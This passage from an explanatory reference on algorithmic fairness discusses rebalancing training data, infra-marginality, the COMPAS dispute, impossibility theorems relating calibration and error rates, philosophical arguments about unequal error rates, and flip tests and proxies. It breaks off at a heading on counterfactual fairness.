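- a 12-point difference in base rates instead of 6, by removing white defendants who reoffended
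- equal numbers of Black and white defendants within each outcome, which makes both group sizes and base rates equal

The last kind, which they call "balanced outcomes", produced the most unfair models. XGBoost was also less fair than logistic regression in all five settings without being much more accurate. The experiment shows that equalising base rates and group sizes is not enough to remove a gap, but the differences were only a few points throughout, too small to show that balancing does great harm.

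They tested each model both on the untouched 20% and on people drawn from the same altered data as the training set. Differences in false positive and false negative rates were similar in the two tests. When the test data have equal base rates, the base-rate term is zero, and any remaining gap must come from differences in error rates. On the untouched cases, the term is nonzero as long as the model is useful, because altering the training data does not change which of the people tested reoffended.

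Li and colleagues leave the explanation for the "balanced outcomes" result to future work. A change in the overall rate of reoffending, caused by the removals, may explain it. Matching the white defendants to the Black defendants within each outcome raised the white defendants' base rate in the training data from about 40% to 46%. A model trained on such data would probably label more people high risk, which could widen the gaps. In the "equal base rates" setting, by contrast, the Black defendants' rate fell to the white defendants' level. An experiment that held the overall rate constant could separate the effect of the rate from the effect of balancing.

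### Later tests of balancing

The relative sizes of two groups can affect the gap even when nothing within either group changes. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves that, under restrictive conditions, overrepresenting one group creates a gap that grows at least in proportion to the imbalance. A model trained on both groups together mostly learns the pattern of the larger one. If people in the smaller group are more likely to have a positive outcome than people in the larger group with the same features, the model will underestimate their chances. A lower base rate in the smaller group works against this effect, so the group's advantage must be large enough to outweigh it.

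Experiments give mixed results. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) varied the groups' shares in intensive care data. With ordinary random sampling, increasing a group's share improved predictions for that group or left them no worse. The researchers still concluded that factors other than representation must affect fairness. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), resampling image and text data narrowed the accuracy gap under some group definitions and widened it under others.

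Balancing appears to work much better on the German, Bail and Credit datasets than in Wisconsin. Li, Dong and colleagues sorted the training data into four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome, then either gave people in small cells more weight or copied them until all four cells were the same size. The table shows the demographic parity gaps for GraphSAGE.

| | German | Bail | Credit |
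|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GraphSAGE | 28.2 | 3.8 | 15.9 |
| With reweighting | 4.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| With copying | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The German result is the least convincing. Accuracy and F1 imply that the plain network approved about 79% of borrowers, the reweighted one 90% and the one trained with copies 97%. All three terms shrink towards zero as a model gets closer to approving everyone. The rise in approvals is also odd, because balancing gives defaulters more influence and should normally lead to more refusals. How the researchers chose the final version of each model may have had more effect than the balancing did.

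The credit data provides better evidence. The reweighted network approved about 72% of card holders and the plain network 73%, with accuracies of 75.2% and 75.8%, but the reweighted network's gap was 11 points smaller. Since the base rates of the people tested did not change, most of this improvement must have come from more equal error rates. In the Wisconsin data, unequal error rates between Black and white defendants accounted for only about 3 points of the gap, which may be why balancing helped on the credit data but not there.

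On Bail, the reported results imply that the reweighted network had a large equalized odds gap, even though its demographic parity gap was only 0.7 points and its equal opportunity gap 1.0. The base rates differ by 7.5 points, and the network's accuracy and F1 imply a true positive rate of about 82% and a false positive rate of 9%, so the difference in base rates alone would produce a demographic parity gap of about 5 points. Because the true positive rates are nearly equal across groups, the false positive rates must differ by roughly 7 to 10 points to cancel this. The false positive rate would then be at least twice as high in the group with the lower base rate.

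## Why do equalized odds gaps appear when everyone faces the same rule?

Equalized odds gaps can appear under a single rule because error rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group. A lender can know every applicant's chance of repaying, apply one cut-off to everyone, and still have an equalized odds gap of 29 percentage points, as in the example below. The same effect was central to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants. Researchers have since proved that scores can rarely be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups. Philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

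### Correct scores and a single cut-off

Suppose a lender scores applicants by their chance of repaying. If the scores are calibrated, people with a score of 0.8 repay equally often in every group, so the lender has no financial reason to treat two people with the same score differently. The lender still has to choose a cut-off. If a repaid loan earns g and a default costs c, approving someone with a chance p of repaying is worthwhile when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

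p > c / (g + c)

If g and c are equal, the cut-off is 0.5.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a more general version of this formula. They argue that a single cut-off is often the fairest policy because it holds people of equal risk to the same standard, regardless of group. This argument depends on mistakes being about equally harmful for everyone.

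Suppose every applicant has either a 0.8 or a 0.4 chance of repaying, and the lender knows which. The lender approves everyone whose chance is above 0.5.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 0.8 chance (approved) | 60 | 30 |
| People with a 0.4 chance (refused) | 40 | 70 |
| Repayers approved | 48 of 64 | 24 of 52 |
| Defaulters approved | 12 of 36 | 6 of 48 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 46% |
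| False positive rate | 33% | 12.5% |
| Share of approved people who repaid | 80% | 80% |

The true positive rates differ by 29 points and the false positive rates by 21, so the equalized odds gap is 29 points. The selection rates differ by 30 points, although the base rates (64% and 52%) differ by only 12. Group membership plays no part in any decision, so an applicant with the same chance of repaying would get the same decision in either group.

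The gap arises because some repayers looked safer than others in advance. In group 1, 48 of the 64 people who repaid had a 0.8 chance of repaying and got a loan. In group 2, more than half of the repayers had only a 0.4 chance, and the lender could not tell them apart from the defaulters with the same score.

Equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates either. A third group could have 100 people who each have a 0.52 chance of repaying. Its base rate would be the same as group 2's, but the lender would approve everyone in it, so its true and false positive rates would both be 100%. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the spread of scores depends on the features available. Informative features move scores towards 0 and 1, while weak ones leave most people's scores near their group's average.

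### The problem of infra-marginality

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the cut-off, and people just above or below it show what standard the lender applies. Error rates also count people far from the margin, who would get the same decision under many different cut-offs.

Researchers first encountered the problem when testing human decisions for discrimination. The benchmark test compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, usually after adjusting for other differences between the groups. A demographic parity gap is the same comparison without the adjustment. As an alternative, the economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often the decisions succeed. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally good minority applicants. *A Simple, Statistically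 Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the outcome test as one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the outcome test can fail. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that police search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although the cut-off is the same for both groups.

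In their other, more troubling example, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. These results could arise if police searched red drivers above a 30% risk of carrying contraband and blue drivers above 35%, which would disadvantage the red group. But the same four percentages could arise if the cut-off for blue drivers were 25% and their risks were more spread out, and then the blue group would be disadvantaged. Comparing search and success rates therefore can't show which group is disadvantaged.

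Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a threshold test, which jointly estimates each group's cut-off and distribution of risk. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test's results misleading in practice. Their method needs assumptions about the shape of each group's risk distribution and how it varies between police departments, because different combinations of cut-offs and distributions can fit the same observed rates.

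The effect can be large in real data. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screened everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. A 2-point difference in base rates therefore comes with 12-point gaps in both the screening rate and the false positive rate. Equalising these rates would mean screening some lower-risk people while missing some at higher risk.

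Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, the best single cut-off violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. "Almost every" means that the exceptions would have zero probability if someone drew the distributions at random from a smooth range of possibilities. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it does not show that the gaps are usually large.

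#### Error rates and the quality of information

Equal error rates may not encourage better data, although Hardt and colleagues hoped they would. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this idea on defendants from Broward County, Florida. They estimated each person's risk of a new arrest for violence and supposed that a court detained everyone whose risk was above 25%. Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, but the model ranked defendants by risk about equally well within each group (an AUROC of 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants).

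The researchers then made the predictions for Black defendants worse by pooling high-risk and low-risk people and giving everyone in the pool the average score. This put fewer people above the cut-off, so the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants when the AUROC for Black defendants was 57%, barely better than chance. A developer could therefore equalize false positive rates, which is half of equalized odds, by discarding information. The full criterion is harder to meet this way, because pooling also lowers the true positive rate.

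Calibration also has a weakness, which a change to the lending example shows. Suppose the two groups live in different neighbourhoods, and the lender uses a cut-off of 0.6 but scores people only by their neighbourhood's average repayment rate. Everyone in group 1 gets 0.64 and everyone in group 2 gets 0.52. These scores are calibrated because they match each group's actual repayment rate. But the lender approves all of group 1, including the 40 people with a 0.4 chance of repaying, and refuses all of group 2, including the 30 with a 0.8 chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods. The equalized odds gap would be 100 points, so the measure does detect this strategy. However, as the earlier example showed, a gap also appears when a lender uses correct individual scores.

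### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The COMPAS dataset contains these scores. The program's maker, Northpointe, did not use race as an input. In Broward County, judges used the scores mainly when deciding whom to release before trial.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". It had enough follow-up to calculate error rates for 7,214 people, including the Black and white defendants in this table.

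| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labeled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those labeled low risk | 35% | 29% |

(The positive outcome here is reoffending. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.)

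In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the risk-scoring program made mistakes about Black and white defendants at similar rates but in very different ways. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be labeled higher risk as white defendants who did not. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely to be labeled low risk than Black defendants who did. The equalized odds gap was 21 points, far more than the margin of error of about 3 points for a sample this large.

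Northpointe replied in a paper that the scores satisfied predictive parity, meaning that people labeled higher risk reoffend equally often in each group. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, found that the scores were calibrated by race.

ProPublica's own counts mostly support Northpointe on predictive parity. Among people labeled higher risk, reoffending rates for Black and white defendants differed by 4 percentage points, about the margin of error. Among those labeled low risk, the gap was larger, at 6 points. The low-risk gap can appear even if every score from 1 to 10 is calibrated, because "low" covers scores from 1 to 4 and white defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

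The scores were calibrated by race but not by sex. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

#### ProPublica's answers

ProPublica accepted that different base rates would produce different numbers of higher-risk labels, but argued that this was "not the whole story". COMPAS labeled 59% of Black defendants higher risk when 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. ProPublica treated this as evidence that the program overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. But even when scores are correct, the share of people a cut-off selects rarely equals the base rate. The lender in the example approved 30% of group 2, although 52% would have repaid.

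ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also used likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that higher-scoring white defendants were more likely to reoffend than higher-scoring Black defendants, but its own table shows that 59% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants with higher scores reoffended. Like the error rates, the ratio depends on how risk is spread. In the lending example, it is 2.25 for group 1 and 3.69 for group 2, even though the lender's scores are correct.

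The most substantial answer was ProPublica's regression, which found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and later reoffending. Northpointe objected that the model was misspecified. Adjusting for later reoffending does not fully adjust for risk, because people with the same outcome can have had different chances of reaching it. Among the lender's repayers, for instance, the average score was 0.70 in group 1 and 0.58 in group 2. The other adjustments make the regression a stricter test than comparing raw error rates, but the remaining difference could still come from information that COMPAS used and the regression left out.

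Part of the disagreement came from confusing different percentages. In one reply, ProPublica described 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" as misclassified, but the 45% was the share of Black defendants who did not reoffend who had a higher-risk label. Among defendants with that label, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. Whether COMPAS appears worse for Black or white defendants therefore depends on whether the error rate is calculated among those who did not reoffend or those labeled higher risk.

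ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its two-year data file, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found an equation that explains why both sides could be right about their own measure. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct. In a group of N people:

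- the number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR)
- the number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR
- the number of false positives for each true positive is (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing the second number by the first must give the third, so

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives. With COMPAS's base rates, a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was somewhat wider because the false negative rates also differed.

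The two lending examples also fit the equation. The lender at the start of this reference had equal error rates but a different PPV in each group. In the example with a single cut-off, the PPV was the same in both groups, but the error rates differed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

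- **Calibration within groups:** among people in a group with a score of v, a share v has the positive outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the positive outcome get the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who have the negative outcome get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A little algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of people with the positive outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

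p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

Rearranging gives p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If both groups have the same x and y, this equation allows only one value of p, unless y is 1 and x is 0, in which case every score is perfect and p can take any value. When base rates are equal, the conditions can hold together but don't have to. For example, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies them, but the lender can't use those scores to distinguish between individuals.

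#### How close can a classifier get?

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. Small differences in base rates are common. Comparing the equation above across two groups shows how much imbalance calibration forces. The weighted average of the two gaps in average score equals the difference in base rates multiplied by 1 − (y − x), using the means of the groups' values. This average therefore cannot exceed the difference in base rates, which is less than 8 points on German, Bail and Credit.

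Chouldechova showed that allowing a small difference in positive predictive value (PPV) greatly widens the choice of error rates. If the PPV for Black defendants had to match the 59% for white defendants, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. If the PPVs could differ by 5 points, false negative rates could be equal with a gap of about 8 points in false positive rates, compared with the actual 21. Making both error rates equal would require a PPV of about 70% for Black defendants, 11 points higher than for white defendants. These combinations are arithmetically possible, but a real model might not have enough information to achieve them.

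Cut-offs can turn modest differences in average scores into much larger gaps in decisions. In the lending example, repayers' average scores differ by 12 points, but their approval rates differ by 29 percentage points. Infra-marginality could therefore produce an equal opportunity gap of about 30 points, as large as the graph convolutional network's on the German dataset, even when every group faces the same rule.

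That does not make the network's gap acceptable. The network averages over linked people, which is closer to scoring borrowers by their neighbourhood than to assessing each person's risk. Researchers could investigate the gap by comparing repayment rates in the two groups at each score, though a test set of 250 borrowers would give only a rough answer.

### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

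Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, argues that a gap in false positive rates does not by itself make a procedure unfair. He holds that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the harm that mistakes could do to each person. The cut-off reflects that weight, and miscalibrated scores can distort it. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% risk of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and judges detained everyone with that score. Black defendants would then be detained at a lower level of risk, just as if judges had openly set a stricter standard for them.

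Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a class with the same rubric. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. When the teacher gives a B, it is correct 80% of the time in both sections.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to A papers | 2 | 4 |
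| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that this mistake was four times as likely to happen to A students in his section as to those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the same rubric would have applied to his paper there. Long argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, the unequal rates alone don't give anyone grounds to complain of unfairness.

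The argument depends on Filbert submitting the same paper when he changes sections, in which case he gains nothing. But A papers in section 2 presumably look weaker to the teacher, since otherwise the error rates would be similar. Filbert might reasonably wish he had written an A paper like those common in section 1. This regret seems minor for grades, but a defendant's record may look worse partly because of how others have treated the defendant's group. That is a serious complaint, though it is more about how the record came about than about the rule applied to it.

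Long also argues that requiring equal false positive rates can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk got help. Equalising false negative rates would also shift money towards white defendants, because COMPAS misses a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones. This is a strong objection to treating equal error rates as a general requirement of fairness, but it leaves open whether they matter in particular cases.

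The appeal of equal error rates may come from cases where we know who qualifies. Long imagines a trip open to people under six feet tall. If 150 people qualify and there is room for only 120, a fair lottery gives each a 20% chance of missing out, whether they are men or women. A lender does not know who will repay, and a judge does not know who will reoffend, so neither can hold such a lottery.

Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. The program seems fair to everyone, yet its error rates can differ between the rooms if they contain different mixes of coins. The example isolates infra-marginality well, but a borrower's score, unlike a coin's label,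 depends on which features the lender collected. The redlining example shows that a lender can treat people unfairly by ignoring useful features.

#### Replies

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a role for error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. In her view, an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it isn't unfair in itself. It may mean that the decision-maker cares more about one kind of mistake for one group.

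COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants, and 0.8 among white defendants. But the ratio also differs in the lending example (0.75 for group 1 and 0.21 for group 2), where the lender weighs every mistake the same way. A difference in this ratio, which is Hellman's measure, can therefore be a reason to investigate, but it will often be a false alarm when groups have different spreads of risk. Long accepts that false positive rates can be used in a similar way, so Long and Hellman disagree less about error rates than their conclusions might suggest.

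Chouldechova emphasises who is harmed by mistakes. If a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, then with COMPAS's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who would not. False positive rates still differed among people with few or no earlier offences, including those facing only minor charges. A court should care about this harm even if it uses the same cut-off for everyone. However, these figures do not show whether a different policy would be fairer, because that also depends on the harm from crimes that detention would prevent.

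The false positive rate can mislead even as a measure of harm to a community. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that police start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and that courts release them all as low risk. In the COMPAS data, adding 1,000 such people who did not reoffend would lower the Black false positive rate from 45% to 29%. But 805 people would still be wrongly labeled higher risk, and 1,000 more would have been arrested.

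Long allows that when a group has a high rate of needless detention, the harm to families and neighbourhoods may compound, so that each further mistake does more damage. If so, he would accept a higher cut-off for detaining members of the affected group.

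## Do the gaps show that a model uses group membership?

A group gap alone does not show whether a model uses group membership. On the Credit dataset, one graph network had a demographic parity gap of 11.8 percentage points, but switching the recorded age group changed only 0.02% of its predictions. A model can also rely heavily on group membership and have no gap if the effects of membership cancel out. Researchers can learn more by switching the attribute, comparing people from different groups who are otherwise alike, or working out how group membership affects the other features.

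### The flip test

The flip test switches only the sensitive attribute in each person's record and counts how many predictions change. It requires access to the model, but not to the recorded outcomes.

In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) tested whether switching applicants' sex changed the predictions of a logistic regression trained on the German credit dataset. The model predicted good credit for 81% of married and divorced men and 75% of married and divorced women, a gap of 6 points, although the dataset's faulty sex codes make those labels unreliable. Switching sex changed 8.8% of the predictions.

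The two figures are similar here, but a flip rate counts every change, while a gap reflects only the net effect on each group. In this model, being a married man added slightly more to the score than being a woman, and being a divorced man added slightly less. Switching a woman's record to "male" could therefore help or hurt her, depending on whether the new record described a married or a divorced man. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes how to show the direction of these changes by counting those from refusal to approval separately from those from approval to refusal.

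### Flip rates beside gaps

Agarwal and colleagues published flip rates for five graph networks on German, Bail and Credit, with and without NIFTY, their method for making a network's output less sensitive to the attribute. The table shows six of the 15 combinations of network and dataset. Flip rates are percentages, gaps are demographic parity gaps in percentage points, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation over five runs.

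| | Flip rate, plain | Flip rate, NIFTY | Gap, plain | Gap, NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 21.4 ± 6.7 | 1.1 ± 0.8 | 41.9 ± 5.5 | 15.1 ± 8.2 |
| German, GraphSAGE | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 23.8 ± 6.7 | 6.1 ± 4.9 |
| Bail, GCN | 9.0 ± 3.0 | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 8.5 ± 0.7 | 3.2 ± 0.6 |
| Bail, GraphSAGE | 6.4 ± 1.2 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 1.5 | 6.4 ± 0.7 |
| Credit, GCN | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.6 ± 1.3 | 10.8 ± 5.2 | 12.4 ± 1.6 |
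| Credit, Jumping Knowledge | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 12.7 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 0.1 |

NIFTY lowered the flip rate in all 15 pairs, including the two in which the gap rose (GraphSAGE on Bail and the GCN on Credit).

The German credit dataset offers the best evidence that the gap rises and falls with a model's use of sex. NIFTY lowered both the flip rate and the gap for all five networks, and the two plain networks with the highest flip rates also had the widest gaps. But NIFTY may also have led the networks to refuse fewer people. The GCN's F1 score rose from 80.0% to 82.0%, close to the 82.4% that a model gets by approving everyone. A model that approves everyone has a flip rate and a gap of zero, so a fall in both does not prove that a network learned to ignore sex.

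On Credit, the GCN's flip rate fell while its gap rose by 1.6 points, but both measures vary too much between runs to support a conclusion. The standard error of the change in the gap is about 2.4 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 8. The fall in the flip rate is uncertain too. Its standard deviation of 1.3 around an average of 0.6 implies that about 3% of predictions changed in one run and almost none in the other four.

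A flip rate of 2% could account for the whole 10.8-point gap if most of the changed predictions were in the younger group and went the same way. The flip rate is a share of all card holders, and the younger group makes up only 9% of them, so 10.8% of that group is about 1% of all card holders.

By the same reasoning, switching the attribute can change a group's selection rate by at most the flip rate within that group. For the Jumping Knowledge network with NIFTY, predictions flipped for 0.02% of all card holders, which is less than 0.3% of the younger ones even if every flip was in that group. The gap after the switch must therefore be within 0.3 points of the original 11.8. If the network had produced the gap by using the age column, switching that column should have narrowed or reversed it. This network's gap and flip rate are much better evidence than the GCN's that a large gap can exist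 with almost no direct use of the attribute.

With NIFTY, GraphSAGE's gap on Bail rose by 4.6 points, about six times the standard error over runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The new gap is close to the 7.5-point difference in base rates, and switching race could change it by less than 1 point. The plain network may have used race in a way that narrowed the gap, and NIFTY may have removed that effect. But NIFTY also changes how a network weighs the other features and the links, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of race. Switching race in the plain network and comparing each group's selection rate before and after would test this directly.

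### What the flip test misses

A flip test leaves proxies, the other features that carry information about the group, unchanged. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that, because of segregation, a record with its race switched but its zip code unchanged may describe a kind of person who rarely or never appears in the population. The model was trained on few such people, so its predictions for them may be unreliable.

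In a graph, the flip test also leaves the links unchanged. On Credit, nearly all links join people in the same age group, so a person's neighbours still carry information about age after the switch. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to NIFTY in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, pointing out that switching the attribute does not account for its influence on the other features and the graph.

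It also matters whether researchers switch one person's attribute at a time or everyone's at once. In a GCN on German, a person's own record has a weight of only about 2%, so switching that person's attribute alone should rarely change the prediction. The flip rate of 21% suggests that Agarwal and colleagues switched everyone's at once, although their definition mentions only the person's own attribute. If they switched one person's at a time, part of the 11.8-point gap on Credit could still come from the recorded ages of neighbours.

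Several researchers avoid impossible records by comparing each applicant with a real person. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* matches each applicant with someone from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and similar finances. Guo and colleagues also search the training data for a counterpart with the same outcome, but they compare the network's representations of people instead of their raw features. Neither method guarantees that the matched person is what the applicant would have been like in the other group, because the two may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

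Some papers still use the plain flip as a baseline, for instance *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026). It takes little compute and works well for the narrow question of whether the attribute's own column affects the prediction.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove the gap

Deleting the sensitive attribute leaves any proxies in place but guarantees a flip rate of zero, because the model then receives the same input for the original and switched records. Verma and Rubin retrained their model without the sex features, found that no predictions changed when they switched sex, and concluded that no other feature was acting as a proxy for sex. Their result does not support that conclusion, because no predictions would have changed however many proxies remained.

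Deletion can even make a model rely more on proxies. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use a simple linear setting that makes this easy to calculate. Let S be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and let W be another feature, such as savings:

W = βS + noise

Y = αS + γW + noise

Here α is the part of the outcome that depends on the group itself, β is the difference in average savings between the groups, and γ is the effect of savings on the outcome. A linear model fitted to both S and W gives group A an average score that is higher by

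α + βγ

Now delete S and fit the model again. Savings carry some information about the group, so the learning algorithm changes the weight on savings to make up for the missing column. The gap in average scores becomes

βγ + αR²

R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining feature can predict. Suppose α is 10 points, βγ is 6 points and R² is 0.5. Deleting the group column then reduces the gap from 16 points to 11, rather than to the 6 points that βγ alone would give. The same formula holds with many features, which together usually predict the group better than any one of them. If they predicted it perfectly, deleting the column would leave the gap unchanged.

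Researchers can instead remove the full 10 points by fitting the model with S included, so that savings get their proper weight γ, and then giving everyone the same value of S when making predictions. The remaining gap is the 6 points that come through savings. In this example, a model trained with the attribute ends up with a smaller gap than one trained without it.

### A zero gap can hide different treatment

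Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each group, with these incomes:

| | High income | Middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The lender could require a high income from group A but only a middle income from group B, or it could require a high income from everyone.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Demographic parity gap | Flip rate |
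|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different standards | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30% |
| Same standard | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0% |

With different standards, the gap is zero because the easier requirement for group B exactly offsets its lower incomes, but all 60 applicants with middle incomes would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group. With the same standard, no decision depends on the group, and the gap is 30 points. A researcher who looked only at the gap would misidentify which policy uses group membership.

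Equalized odds can miss different treatment as well. Suppose half of each group own their homes, and owners and renters repay equally often. A model that approves only owners in group A and only renters in group B approves 50% of each group, with equal error rates. Its demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are both zero, but its flip rate is 100%.

### Holding other factors fixed

A conditional comparison measures the gap among people who are alike in factors the lender may legitimately consider. In the income example, it gives the right answer for both policies. The policy with different standards for each group produces a gap of 100 points among middle-income applicants, and the policy with the same standard for everyone produces no gap at any income.

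In the best-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of men than of women to graduate study overall in 1973, but the difference mostly disappeared within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Fair Enough?* (2023) treats the choice of department as an indirect path from sex to admission.

Holding the department fixed makes sense when the question is whether departments treated men and women differently. But it would hide part of the disadvantage if the university had given fewer places to the subjects that attracted women, or if schools had steered girls away from certain subjects. Similarly, a lender that refused loans in minority neighbourhoods would show no gap between groups within a neighbourhood.

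In Verma and Rubin's results on the German credit dataset, the gap between men and women reversed after they controlled for credit amount, credit history, employment and age. The model predicted good credit for 81% of men and 75% of women before the controls, and for 46% of men and 49% of women after them. The later rates are so far below the overall ones that they probably describe one particular kind of applicant, but Verma and Rubin do not say which. They also treat age as a legitimate factor, although it is the sensitive attribute in the Credit graph.

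People disagree about which factors are legitimate. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 people in the United States which factors a tool for predicting recidivism should use. Of these, 91.5% supported using criminal history, but only 35.5% would allow age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. All participants had a bachelor's degree, so the figures may not represent the public.

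In the same study, participants judged whether it was fair for pairs of defendants with similar records to receive opposite risk predictions. They called 54% of the pairs' predictions fair when they saw no demographic information, 56% when they also saw race, 54% with sex and 58% with age. The differences between these percentages were not statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless recommend considering age and sex, but not race, when deciding which defendants are comparable. Their case for age rests partly on legal arguments and participants' written reasons.

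Sample size also limits conditional comparisons. Dividing each of four factors into three bands gives 81 combinations. The usual German test set of 250 people would then have about three people in each, too few to compare groups reliably.

### Tracing the paths from group to decision

Causal methods replace the single choice of what to hold fixed with a diagram of how the variables affect one another. The version that Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2018 distinguishes three ways in which a group and a decision can be connected:

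- On a **direct** path, the decision depends on group membership itself.
- On an **indirect** path, group membership affects something else, such as income or a criminal record, and the decision depends on that.
- On a **confounded** path, also called spurious, group membership has no effect. Some other factor, such as age, differs between the groups and affects the decision.

#### Counterfactual fairness

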